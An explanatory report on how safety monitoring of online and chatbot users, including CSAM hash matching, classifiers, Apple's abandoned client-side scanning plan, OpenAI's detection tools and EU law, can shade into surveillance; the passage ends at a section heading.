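# When safety monitoring of AI users becomes surveillance

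## What safety monitoring is and how it can turn into surveillance

Safety monitoring means examining what the users of a service do or write in order to detect harm to them or by them. Companies that run chatbots, social networks, photo storage and school software do it to find images of child sexual abuse, plans for violence, fraud and hacking, and to keep children out of adult products. Few people object to those aims, but a company can rarely find the small number of users it is looking for without examining everyone else, and its tools will usually work for other purposes too. For example, software that can search a hundred million conversations for a bomb plot can also search them for labor strike plans or a leaked document.

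Whether to call safety monitoring surveillance depends largely on how one defines the word, and the choice is easier to follow once one knows how the monitoring works.

### How a monitoring system works

Most monitoring systems have the same six parts: collection, automated detection, human review, action against the account, disclosure to others and retention.

Chatbot companies usually collect user data for reasons unrelated to safety. A company has to receive a question in order to answer it. It also learns the user's account name, payment details, device and rough location, and it stores much of this for ordinary business reasons. The monitoring system uses this existing data.

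Automated detection works in one of two ways. In matching, software compares each file with a list of files already identified as illegal, so it can find only what is on the list. Services use this method to find known photographs of child abuse. The other method uses a classifier, a model that assigns content or an account to a category such as "threat" or "under 18", usually with a score. The company picks a threshold, and anything that scores above it gets a flag, an automated mark that sends the item for further action or human review. A lower threshold catches more offenders but also flags more harmless people. A classifier can find material nobody has seen before, and its operators can make it detect a new category by retraining it or, if it is a large language model, by rewriting a paragraph of instructions.

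Next, an employee or contractor reads the flagged item and decides whether the classifier was right to flag it. A sentence about poisoning a husband may come from a would-be murderer or a crime novelist, and the reviewer often cannot tell which without reading the messages around it. Human review therefore corrects the classifier's mistakes, but it also means that a stranger reads private conversations, many of them from people who did nothing wrong.

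If the reviewer confirms the flag, the company can warn the user, restrict some features, or suspend or close the account. It may also tell someone else, such as the police, a child-protection body, a parent or a school. Reporting a user to the police on the company's own initiative, as OpenAI does with some threats of violence in ChatGPT, is called a referral. This differs from answering a warrant or court order, where an outside authority picks the target.

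Monitoring also involves retention, which is how long the company keeps the data, including copies that remain after a user presses delete. Companies have decent reasons to keep flagged material. A banned user may appeal, police may need evidence, and engineers want examples to improve the classifier. But someone can later ask for any data the company keeps.

### The arithmetic of rare harms

When the harm is rare, most flags fall on harmless people even if the detector is very good. Suppose a service has 100 million users, of whom 1,000 are plotting an attack, and its detector catches 90% of the plotters and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It catches 900 plotters, misses 100, and flags 99,999 people who are not plotting anything. Of its 100,899 flags, about one in 112 is correct.

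In general, let *p* be the share of users who are plotters, *s* the share of plotters the detector catches, and *f* the share of harmless users it wrongly flags (a flag on something harmless is a false positive). The share of flags that are right is then

*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Here *p* is 0.00001 and *f* is 0.001, a hundred times larger, which is why there are roughly a hundred false alarms for each real one. Changing the hypothetical detector shows which number matters:

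| Plotters caught | Harmless users wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 900 | about 100,000 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 1,000 | about 100,000 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 900 | about 10,000 | 8% |
| 90% | 0.001% | 900 | about 1,000 | 47% |

Catching every plotter barely raises the share of flags that are right. Reducing false alarms raises it more, but the false alarm rate has to fall to one in 100,000 before nearly half the flags are right.

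A flagged user in the original example is about 890 times as likely to be a plotter as a user picked at random, so the detector is useful as a first filter, but a flag alone is far from enough to justify a police visit. Suppose human reviewers then keep 90% of the true flags and dismiss 99% of the false ones. That leaves 810 plotters and about 1,000 harmless people, a list an investigator could use. To produce it, the reviewers have opened the conversations of about 100,000 people who were planning nothing.

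The example also assumes that the detector runs once. If it ran every month and its mistakes fell on different people each time, it would flag about 1.2 million harmless users in a year. In practice, the mistakes would probably cluster on the same people, such as horror writers, so fewer users would be flagged in total, but those users would be flagged repeatedly.

In practice, nobody knows *p*, because a company can count the flags its reviewers confirm but not the plotters its detector missed. Reviewers who face a hundred false alarms for each real one will also want more information, such as earlier conversations or the account's history. Each request is reasonable, but it expands the monitoring.

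### Two meanings of surveillance

The sociologist David Lyon gave one of the standard definitions of surveillance, which he restates in *Surveillance* (2022) as "focused, systematic and routine attention to personal details" with the aim of influence, management, protection or direction. A company that scans every message for bomb plots meets this definition from the first day, because the attention is systematic, the details are personal, and protection is one of the listed aims.

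Lyon means this definition to be fairly neutral. The word "surveillance" comes from the French for "watching over", and Lyon accepts that it can be appropriate vigilance against attack, disease or crime, as much a matter of care as of control. The word took on its darker sense in the mid-twentieth century, with Nazism, authoritarian communism and Orwell. The definition also does not require a human watcher. Lyon points out that an organisation can make people visible by collecting, analysing, interpreting and acting on data, without any operator deliberately attending to them. The monitoring system described above works in much the same way, which undercuts the common reassurance that only a machine reads the messages.

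Elsewhere Lyon applies to Google a version of the definition that lists control, influence and management but not protection. The difference matters little here, because a system that suspends accounts manages its users, whatever else it does.

Other usages are narrower. Lyon writes that "monitoring" suggests regular checking and reporting. People who prefer that word tend to care whether the checking works, while people who say "surveillance" tend to care about power. Lyon also cites an American legal definition, "the act of observing another in order to gather evidence". This would exclude a company that merely blocks a dangerous answer but include one that saves the exchange for the police.

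A narrower definition of surveillance is more useful for telling when safety monitoring has turned into it. A general surveillance capability is the ability to search or profile any user for purposes chosen later, beyond the harm the system's builders set out to find. A filter that compares uploads with a fixed list of illegal photographs, and keeps nothing when there is no match, gives its owner very little of this ability, while a searchable archive of everyone's conversations gives a great deal.

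Whether safety monitoring can become surveillance depends on the definition. In Lyon's broad sense, it is always surveillance, and the remaining question is whether a given system does enough good to be justified. Under the narrow definition, monitoring becomes surveillance through a change that can be dated and supported with evidence. But this definition can make a vast and intrusive system look acceptable merely because its owner has stuck to one purpose. The narrow distinction is also a matter of degree. A chatbot company that stores conversations in searchable form already has much of the technical ability needed for surveillance, so the practical differences lie in which employees can run which searches, and at whose request.

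### Function creep

The gradual slide from one purpose to others is usually called function creep, or mission creep. Bert-Jaap Koops, a legal scholar at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, noted that hundreds of publications a year used the term but none had analysed the concept. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity".

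The key phrase in that definition is "imperceptibly transformative". Creep changes what a system does, and people don't notice the change as it happens. A threat detector that goes from one million users to two million has grown, but it has not crept, because it still does the same thing. Koops argues that the change looks linear but is not. Suppose a company adds one category to its classifier every few months: threats, then self-harm, then drug use, then extremist sympathies. Each addition looks like a small extension of what the system already does. By the twentieth, the company holds something like a psychological and political profile of every user, although no one ever decided to build one.

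Function creep differs from open change because it happens without proper debate. A parliament that debates and passes a bill to give police access to a health database may transform the database just as thoroughly, and may be making a mistake, but opponents knew what was at stake and had a chance to stop it. For Koops, to call something function creep is to draw attention to the change in kind and call for the debate that should have taken place.

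An essay from the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, objects that this treats creep as an exception. It argues that the capacity to take on new functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems, so repurposing is normal and people should expect it. The objection is strong for classifiers built on language models, which an operator can easily retarget, but weaker for a system that can only match a fixed list. Even if every system tends to creep, it is still useful to know which changes were debated.

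### Five ways a system can widen

A monitoring system can widen in five ways. Suppose a chatbot company starts with a classifier that looks for planned violence in the messages of adult users in one country.

1. It can look for more kinds of content. The company adds fraud, then self-harm, then insults to public officials.
2. It can watch more people. The company extends the classifier to other countries, to teenagers, or to business customers whose contracts used to exempt them.
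3. It can read or link more data about each person. The classifier used to see one message at a time and now sees the whole history of the account, or the user's email.
4. More recipients can get the results. Flags that once stayed with a small safety team now go to police, parents or employers.
5. The company can store the data for longer or put it to new uses, for example by keeping flagged conversations for five years instead of thirty days, or by training new models on them.

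These changes can happen separately, and they compound. Doubling the storage period matters more after the company has started to link accounts, because each stored record then contains more. Users are also unlikely to notice most of the changes. They may learn of a new rule when the company enforces it, but nothing on the screen shows them that their data is being stored for longer or shared with another recipient.

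Widening a monitoring system is not always creep, since a company may announce the change and invite objections first. It can also help users. Reading more of a conversation can keep a novelist from being wrongly banned, so the most obvious way to reduce false positives also widens the system.

### Purpose limitation in European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, addresses this problem with a rule called purpose limitation. Article 5(1)(b) requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids them to process it further in a way incompatible with those purposes. Processing includes collection, storage, retrieval, use and disclosure, according to the definition in Article 4(2), as reproduced by GUARDINT, a research project on the oversight of intelligence agencies. The rule therefore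 covers every part of a monitoring system that handles personal data.

New purposes are still possible. A company may adopt one if the person consents, or if an EU or national law provides for it as a necessary and proportionate way to protect certain public interests, among them the prevention of crime. Failing both, Article 6(4) sets a compatibility test, in which the company must take five things into account:

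- any link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context in which it collected the data, and in particular its relationship with the people concerned
- the nature of the data, especially if it is sensitive (health, religion) or relates to criminal convictions
- the possible consequences for those people
- safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes

With good safeguards, a company would have a fair chance of passing the test if it reused flagged threats to make its threat classifier more accurate, but it would almost certainly fail if it sold them to an insurer. The test also restrains a company more if the purpose it stated at the start was narrow. "Detecting planned violence" rules out many later uses, while "keeping the platform safe" rules out very few, although a regulator might find the latter too vague to count as "specified".

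Under Recital 50, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, a company has a legitimate interest in reporting possible crimes or threats to public security and sending the relevant data to the authorities. As worded in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*, this covers individual cases, or several cases relating to the same criminal act, and does not override a binding duty of secrecy. A referral about one user fits that description, but a standing feed of everyone a classifier flags does not easily fit it. Once the police have the data, a separate EU directive on law enforcement, rather than the GDPR, governs what they do with it.

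National law can allow more reuse of personal data. Section 41 of Ireland's *Data Protection Act 2018* makes reuse for a new purpose lawful where it is necessary and proportionate for preventing, detecting, investigating or prosecuting crime, or for preventing threats to security. This matters beyond Ireland because many American technology companies have their European headquarters there. Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and Annex 2 of that law now goes further, treating any reuse that is necessary to protect public security as compatible with the original purpose. The law does not define public security, but the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, says it is likely to include protection against crime, disasters and other risks to life, safety and wellbeing. A British company must still show that the reuse is necessary, but it does not have to weigh the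 usual factors for deciding whether the new purpose is compatible.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) includes a draft text from June 2026 that would reword Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR. Further processing for public-interest archiving, scientific or historical research, or statistics would count as compatible with the original purpose, whatever the result of an Article 6(4) test. The test would still apply to everything else, including advertising and most disclosures.

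EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, argues that this weakens purpose limitation and could let large-scale commercial AI development pass as research. The definition of research matters more than the rewording, which is a modest step because the present article already deems such research "not incompatible" with the original purpose. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the Commission's proposed definition does not exclude work that also serves a commercial interest, which would greatly expand the exemption. The Council of the EU, in a note from its presidency, responded with a definition based on principles such as autonomy, independence and verifiable results. It is unclear whether an in-house study of stored chatbot conversations would meet the Council's definition.

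None of this is law yet. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. That position would keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*) and let companies train AI on personal data where they have a legitimate interest, subject to a right to object (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament settles its own position, which Rudl says should happen in February 2027. Until the two institutions agree on a text, Articles 5(1)(b) and 6(4) apply as they have since 2018.

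## Photo matching for child abuse images, from PhotoDNA to chatbots

Photo matching is the narrowest form of safety monitoring in wide use. It looks for copies of photographs that child-protection staff have already identified as child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Microsoft built the best-known tool, PhotoDNA, in 2009 with Hany Farid, a computer scientist then at Dartmouth College, and gave it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American nonprofit that collects reports of such material. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the same pictures circulate for years and every viewing harms the child again. Photo matching is therefore valuable even though it recognizes only known pictures.

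### How a perceptual hash works

Computers often recognize a file by a code computed from its exact contents, but that code changes completely if someone resizes the picture or saves it again. A perceptual hash is a short code that stays nearly the same through such edits. PhotoDNA works roughly like this:

1. The software shrinks the picture to a standard size and removes the color.
2. It lays a grid over the result and measures how the brightness changes within each cell.
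3. It writes the measurements down as a list of 144 numbers, which is the hash.
4. It compares this list with the hashes of known pictures. If the total difference from one of them falls below a cutoff, the two pictures match.

Compressing a photograph shifts each number in its hash a little, so the copy's hash stays close to the original's, while an unrelated photograph's hash is usually far from it. A looser cutoff for a match catches more heavily edited copies but also produces more false positives.

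A company that uses such a tool does not need to hold any illegal pictures. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual arrangement. The company chooses a hashing method, and a body legally allowed to keep the images, such as NCMEC or Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, returns a list of hashes. The company's servers then check everything users upload. Employees may look at the matches, and the company reports the confirmed ones.

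Because matching relies on a list of known images, it is narrower than classifying. A parent's own snapshot of a child in the bath is not on the list, so a matching system will rarely flag it. A classifier scores every picture, including that one, and can mistake it for abuse.

Abelson and colleagues point out that both methods need access to the unencrypted picture and depend on material that a third party may control. Nobody can tell from a hash alone whether it stands for an abuse image or a cartoon of a president. Users therefore have to trust whoever keeps the list of hashes, because that list determines which images are flagged.

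### From known abuse images to terrorism and new photographs

In December 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of hashes of terrorist images and videos, and in 2017 they founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which came to run it. The technique was much the same as for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), but terrorist content is a far less clear category. Possessing CSAM is a crime in most countries, and a trained reviewer can usually recognize it on sight, whereas the same execution video may be propaganda in one post and evidence of a war crime in another.

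At first GIFCT largely tied the database to groups on a United Nations sanctions list. That left out the man who livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, so the companies expanded it to include footage of such attacks. In 2021 GIFCT announced that it would add attackers' manifestos and other documents. Every addition had a good reason, which is also how Koops describes function creep. No legislature voted on the changes, but GIFCT did announce them, and each member still decides whether to remove matching content.

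Classifiers try to recognize unknown abuse images instead of matching files to known ones. Google began offering one to other organizations in 2018, and Thorn, an American nonprofit that builds child-safety software, sells another. The case for them is strong. *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), from ROOST, a nonprofit that makes free safety tools, cites sextortion, sadistic online exploitation and AI-generated images as sources of new material, which cannot match an existing hash. New images also matter because they may come from a child who is still being abused, while a known image may lead police to someone who collected it years after the crime.

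In August 2022, The New York Times reported a case in which Google mistook medical photographs for child abuse images. In February 2021, a San Francisco father, whom the paper called Mark, photographed his toddler's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. His phone automatically copied them to his Google account. Google's software flagged them, and two days later the company disabled the account. It also reported him through NCMEC, and the San Francisco police opened an investigation. An investigator used a warrant to obtain his searches, location history, messages and stored photographs, and concluded that no crime had occurred. Google still refused to restore the account, which had held his email, contacts and phone service.

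PhotoDNA would almost certainly not have flagged those photographs, because they were not on a list of known abuse images. Human review is the usual remedy for a classifier's mistakes, but it failed here because the reviewers saw the pictures without the medical messages that explained them. A system built to look for one kind of image ended up giving the police a record of almost everything the man had done online. The Times found a second father, in Houston, with a very similar story. Two cases are too few to estimate the error rate of a company that disabled more than 270,000 accounts over child abuse material in 2021, but they show that a single flag can have far-reaching consequences.

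### Why American companies may search but need not

Section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code requires an online service that gains actual knowledge of apparent CSAM to report it to NCMEC's CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible. The section explicitly does not require companies to monitor their users or search for such material. A CyberTipline report therefore falls between a voluntary referral to police and a response to a legal demand, because the company chooses whether to search but must report what it finds.

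Congress has a constitutional reason to keep scanning voluntary. The Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, restrains the government and anyone acting as its agent, but not a private company acting for itself. Police can generally use what a private party found on its own. If Congress ordered every service to scan its users' files, defendants would argue that the company had searched their files for the government without a warrant. A judge who agreed could exclude the evidence, and some defendants might go free as a result.

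Two appeals court rulings show how fine the line is between repeating a company's search and going beyond it. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software matched one of four images attached to an email. AOL forwarded the email unopened, and an NCMEC analyst opened it and looked at all four. In an opinion by Neil Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice, the court held that NCMEC was a governmental entity or agent and that its analyst had searched further than AOL had. Ackerman's conviction still stood because the courts later found that the analyst had acted in good faith.

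In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched four attachments to known child abuse images, and a police officer viewed them without a warrant. No Google employee had opened them. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, ruled the search unconstitutional and threw out the conviction, because the officer learned more by viewing the files than Google had from the match. Two other federal appeals courts had allowed police to open hash-matched files, so the rule depends on where the case arises. After *Wilson*, the safest course for a company in California is to have an employee look at each image before reporting it, so human review serves a legal purpose as well as catching errors.

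In 2024, Congress extended the reporting duty to child sex trafficking and the enticement of minors, and increased how long a company must preserve the contents of a report from 90 days to a year. When a company retains material after a flag, it therefore does so partly because the law requires it.

### Apple's plan to match photographs on the phone

Companies don't have to search for CSAM, so a large one can decline to. Apple did little scanning of iCloud Photos, its online photo storage, before August 2021, when it announced a plan to look for known CSAM there without learning anything about customers' other pictures. The plan used client-side scanning, which checks content on the user's own device before it is encrypted or sent.

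Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) and its longer security review set out how the system would work:

1. Apple would take only those hashes that at least two child-safety organizations had submitted independently, from countries under different governments. It would encrypt the resulting list and include it in the operating system of every iPhone.
2. When a photograph was about to go to iCloud Photos, the phone would compute its NeuralHash, Apple's version of a perceptual hash, and compare it with the encrypted list.
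3. The phone would write the result into an encrypted "safety voucher", together with a low-resolution copy of the photograph, and upload both voucher and photograph. The phone itself could not read the result.
4. Apple's servers could open the matching vouchers only after an account had passed a threshold, initially about 30 matches. The other vouchers would stay closed.
5. A second, independent hash would check the opened images, and then an Apple employee would look at them. If they were CSAM, Apple would disable the account and report it to NCMEC.

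This was possible because NeuralHash is meant to give an altered copy of a picture the same hash as the original, while PhotoDNA gives it a similar one (Caudill, 2021). *How Apple intends checking images for CSAM* (The Eclectic Light Company, 2021) describes how a neural network measures the picture's features and the software then reduces each measurement to a single bit. Identical hashes suit private set intersection, a technique that lets two parties find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest.

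The threshold relied on another technique, threshold secret sharing. Each matching voucher carried one piece of a key, and any 30 or so pieces could rebuild the key, while fewer revealed nothing about it. The principle is that two points determine a straight line, but infinitely many lines pass through a single point. Phones would also upload dummy vouchers so that Apple could not count the matches in an account below the threshold.

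Apple claimed that the chance of wrongly flagging an account was below one in a trillion. In the security review, Apple (2021) reports that it tested NeuralHash on 100 million innocent photographs and found three false matches, then found none in a further 500,000 pornographic pictures of adults. To calculate the chance for an account, it assumed a much higher rate of one false match per million photographs.

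The threshold does most of the work. Let a library contain *N* photographs, each with a chance *q* of a false match, and let λ = *Nq* be the expected number of false matches. If the errors are independent and λ is small, the chance of at least *t* false matches is about

λ<sup>*t*</sup> / *t*!

With Apple's pessimistic *q* and a library of 20,000 photographs, λ is 0.02. For a hypothetical billion such accounts, this gives:

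| Matches needed before anyone looks | Innocent accounts flagged, per billion |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 20 million |
| 2 | about 200,000 |
| 3 | about 1,300 |
| 5 | fewer than one |
| 30 | effectively none |

A threshold of five matches would be enough to protect an ordinary customer from being falsely flagged. Apple chose 30 because it assumed that every library was larger than the largest that actually existed. By the same formula, even a library of four million photographs has less than a one in a trillion chance of being falsely flagged. Few monitoring systems so completely avoid the problem that false alarms can outnumber real cases when the harm is rare. But someone with 20 known abuse images, or with thousands of new ones, would go undetected.

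The claim is weaker than the formula suggests, because false matches may not be independent. Ten nearly identical photos of a beach could all match the same entry by accident. People can also cause false matches on purpose. Within two weeks of the announcement, a developer had extracted a version of NeuralHash from Apple's software, and others had made harmless pictures with matching hashes. An attacker could send such pictures to a victim, which is why Apple included the second hash and the human reviewer. These safeguards make a false report unlikely, but tests on ordinary photographs cannot show how well a system resists people trying to fool it.

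Child-protection groups saw great promise in the plan, and WeProtect Global Alliance titled its piece *Apple’s fresh approach to child protection can be a game-changer*. Parents in Mark's position also had little to fear from it. According to Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), the system looked for known images and was not designed to find other pictures of naked children.

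### The argument over who controls the list

Abelson and colleagues, fourteen computer security researchers including several pioneers of modern cryptography, published the most complete case against client-side scanning in October 2021. They accepted that Apple had used some of the best people in the field but argued that the system they produced was still unsafe.

Abelson and colleagues objected mainly to what a government could do with the system later. They argued that only policy decisions would keep the scanning limited to abuse images, and that a software update could extend it to text, voice or video. The Five Eyes governments (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) spoke of child abuse, but the European Union's proposals already covered terrorism and organized crime too. Scanning private messages for child abuse later became the subject of a long dispute in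 the EU. Abelson and colleagues also expected pressure to add face recognition, since NCMEC's mission includes finding missing children.

They also objected to moving the scan onto the phone because software there can reach notes and photographs that would never have left the device, while a company that scans its own servers examines only what customers have chosen to hand over. The line between private and shared material would then depend on a setting. They called scanning on the phone bulk interception and said the law should treat it like wiretapping. They also warned that it would give criminals, hostile states and abusive partners a new way to attack the device, and that scanning entire populations would produce more reports than anyone could handle carefully.

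Apple answered that it would refuse any government's demand to add other images, and that the system's design also protected against such demands. A government would have to get the same picture onto lists in two jurisdictions. Because every iPhone would carry the same list, Apple could not single out a dissident. Outside auditors could check how Apple had built the list. An employee who opened the vouchers and saw a political cartoon would not file a report, so the government would have to coerce the reviewers too.

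This is a good answer to secret tampering but a much weaker one to a public law. If a parliament ordered Apple to search for terrorist videos, the law could also require it to change the two-jurisdiction rule, and Apple would have to comply, fight in court or leave the market. Before the plan, Apple could reply that it had no such tool, but afterward it would have to defend a decision not to use one. Apple's brochure also said of the wider child-safety program that "our efforts will evolve and expand over time". That may have meant only better protection for children, but it was awkward to say this while promising fixed limits.

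The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, joined more than 90 other organizations in a letter asking Apple to stop. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021, but Fortune (2021) reported that privacy advocates still feared "broader abuses". iClarified's *Apple Abandons Planned 'Backdoor' for iPhone* (2022) reported that Apple dropped the plan in December 2022. At about the same time, Apple announced optional end-to-end encryption for stored photographs, which prevents even Apple from viewing them.

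Apple kept a different feature, which warns children about sexually explicit pictures in the Messages app. It runs a classifier, a broader kind of detector than a photo matcher, on the phone. But the feature sends nothing to Apple or the police, and Apple removed a planned alert to parents before release. It is therefore less of a surveillance tool than a photo matcher that reports to the authorities, so assessing surveillance requires knowing who receives the results as well as what kind of detector is used.

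In 2023 Apple accepted much of its critics' argument when the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group, pressed it to explain why it had dropped the system. Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, replied that the company had found no practical way to build it without endangering users' security and privacy, according to TidBITS (2023). IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023) reported that he also warned of "bulk surveillance" and of a desire to search other encrypted messages.

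Victims of abuse then sued Apple for not scanning. Two women, under the names Amy and Jessica, sought to represent about 2,680 people and claimed $32.8 billion. In July 2026 Noël Wise, a federal judge in California, dismissed the case with prejudice, so they cannot bring the same claims again. She held that Apple was protected by section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields online services from liability for what users post. She also found that federal law did not require Apple to use or develop scanning technology, according to IT之家's *美国法院裁定苹果无需为iCloud用户上传内容担责* (2026). The plaintiffs' lawyer said they were considering an appeal, and a similar suit by West Virginia was still pending that month. The judge wrote that the victims "deserve better" and called on Apple and lawmakers to act, Law360's *Apple Again Beats Suit Over CSAM Detection Failures* reported. Apple's decision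 harms victims whose images the plan might have found.

### Photo matching and classifiers in ChatGPT

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, compares uploads with hashes of known CSAM, including Thorn's collection, and runs a classifier to find new images, as it explained in September 2025. Its classifiers also assess text and audio in real time (OpenAI, 2025). A photo-storage service could limit itself to comparing files, but a chatbot can also produce images and stories on request, so its operator has reasons to examine what users ask for as well as what they already have. This widens monitoring in two of the five ways, adding new kinds of content and more data about each person.

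From January to June 2026, OpenAI sent the CyberTipline 126,597 reports covering 126,226 pieces of content, according to its *Trust & transparency*. That is about 700 reports a day, and 160 times the 794 government requests for user data it lists for the same period. OpenAI sent 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025. ROOST warns that such figures reflect detection and reporting rather than the true amount of abuse, and ChatGPT's audience was also growing, so the increase is not evidence that abuse grew by two-thirds. The total also does not measure how many reports led to an arrest, a rescued child or an innocent person's lost account.

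On November 16, 2026, OpenAI released a new image classifier, built with NCMEC's help and free to approved organizations. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that on user-uploaded images the tool would flag 48% fewer pictures than its existing one while finding about as many abusive ones. If the number of correct flags stays the same, the share of flags that are correct rises by a factor of 1/0.52, or about 1.9, which fits OpenAI's statement that a flagged image was about twice as likely to show abuse. This reduces the intrusion on users, because reviewers can open roughly half as many pictures and still find about as many that show abuse.

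Early partners reported varied results. At fal, a company that hosts AI image and video models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. At invideo AI, a video-making service, one flagged case in four led to a ban. The two measures are not the same, but some difference is to be expected because the share of correct flags depends on how much abuse passes through a service. According to ROOST, OpenAI gives a similar warning about real-world traffic in the model card, a document it published on the tool's performance and limits.

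The card also revealed a serious weakness. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the main signal caught 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups, so it missed images of Black children two and a half to four times as often. The tool was also weaker on the youngest children, and OpenAI had not tested it on video. No other maker of such a classifier has published a model card, so outsiders cannot tell whether their products do better. Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI for publishing the numbers and say it should now find the cause and show improvement.

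Giving the classifier away brings more people under monitoring, because small services that could never afford one can now examine their users' uploads. Child-safety groups want this expansion. ROOST says that a few companies file the overwhelming majority of reports, while thousands of registered services report little or nothing, often because they lack tools. To get access, an organization must have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. That requirement reduces careless use, but it also connects every organization that adopts the tool to the police through NCMEC.

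ChatGPT now also warns users who try to find abusive material, explaining the consequences and directing them to specialist help. OpenAI removes the conversation and suspends the user's access for 24 hours, but the help remains available. Repeat offenders may face longer suspensions, a closed account or a report to the authorities. OpenAI consulted the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse, Protect Children, and researchers at the University of Kent and the University of Tasmania on this approach. Joel Scanlan, one of the Tasmania researchers, independently evaluated a trial of the deterrent messages.

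The warnings widen the system because they respond to what a person asks for, which may be a few typed words and no image. But they also give OpenAI an option less severe than a permanent ban or a report, and they may reach people while they can still be persuaded to seek help. A novelist or an abuse survivor whose question triggers the detector by mistake loses access for a day, a much smaller harm than Mark suffered.

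Lawsuits also gave OpenAI a reason to act. Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026) notes that the company faced several over harm to users, especially children. Such lawsuits push companies toward more monitoring even where no law requires it, and Apple's victory in court did not remove that pressure.

OpenAI also began taking part in Lantern, a program launched in 2023 by an industry group called the Tech Coalition. Companies in Lantern share signals about accounts and behavior that break their child-safety policies, as MediaPost's *TikTok Joins Child-Harm Protection Platform Lantern* (2026) describes. A signal may be an email address, a username or the hash of an image. The other companies can look for it on their own services and decide what to do. The argument for sharing signals is that an abuser may meet a child in a game, move to a messaging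 app and store the pictures somewhere else, so each company sees only part of the activity.

Lantern widens the system more clearly than OpenAI's other November measures because it adds recipients and helps them link one person's accounts across services. Companies share signals about breaches of their policies, which can cover more than crime. A mistaken signal could also lead several companies to examine the same innocent person. The main restraint is that companies are supposed to treat a signal as a reason to investigate, and each has to reach its own decision about the account.

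The November package also included software for the police. Its first tool will help child-safety investigators read long chat logs and the data that companies hand over under legal orders, find possible connections and draw up timelines, with links back to the source material. It gives investigators no new right to obtain data, and OpenAI limits access to authorized agencies. But these functions are not specific to child abuse cases, and investigators could use the same software to investigate a protest group or a journalist's sources.

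## The European Union's temporary permission to scan private messages

A company in the United States may search its users' messages for CSAM at any time, but in the European Union the same search is illegal unless legislators make an exception. They first made one in 2021, for three years. They have since extended it, let it lapse and brought it back, and it now runs until 3 April 2028. This history makes the exception a good test of the sunset clause, a provision that ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it.

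### How scanning became unlawful

The EU's ePrivacy Directive of 2002 protects the confidentiality of messages and of traffic data, such as who wrote to whom and when. For years it covered telephone companies but not webmail or messaging apps, so a webmail or messaging company that scanned messages for CSAM had to comply only with the GDPR. A reform of telecoms law then widened the definition of a communications service to include messaging, webmail and internet calls, which came under the directive on 21 December 2020. The directive has no exception for detecting child abuse, and although member states could write their own, not all had. Voluntary scanning therefore lost its legal basis, largely as a side effect of the reform.

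The European Parliament and Council filled the gap in July 2021 with *Regulation (EU) 2021/1232*. It suspends the confidentiality rules for companies that meet its conditions, but they still need a legal basis under the GDPR to handle the data.

The exception covers only messages between people. Public posts and stored photographs fall outside it, and a conversation with a chatbot probably does too, because it involves only one person. In that case, the legality of OpenAI's scanning of ChatGPT in Europe would depend on the GDPR alone.

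### The conditions for scanning

Article 3 of the regulation sets these main conditions:

- A company may scan only for CSAM and for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online in order to abuse them. It may not scan audio.
- It must use the least intrusive technology available. Software that scans text may look for patterns that point to abuse, but it must not be able to deduce the substance of the conversation.
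- Before it uses a technology, the company must assess the effect on privacy and consult a data protection authority.
- An employee must confirm a new image or a suspected case of grooming before the company reports it. Matches with known images do not need this check.
- The company may keep flagged data for at most 12 months. It must delete everything else immediately.
- Each year it must publish how much it scanned, what it found, how many users complained and how often its technology was wrong.

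The regulation also limits what a company may do with flagged data. The company may report the user, block the account, create a hash of confirmed material, handle complaints and answer police requests about child sexual abuse offences. This is stricter than the GDPR's purpose limitation, because the list is closed and a company cannot justify a new use by arguing that it is compatible with the original purpose.

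The condition on text no longer fits the available technology well. A program that looks for certain phrases and a large age difference might meet it, but a large language model, the obvious tool for detecting grooming today, can hardly avoid inferring what a conversation is about.

Companies also kept data for different periods. According to the European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2023), LinkedIn, Meta and Microsoft kept confirmed CSAM for 90 days unless the police asked for longer, and Google kept it for up to 12 months. X kept the account details of people who broke its rules indefinitely, to stop them from opening new accounts. That is hard to reconcile with a 12-month limit, but the Commission did not assess this.

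### Two extensions and a gap

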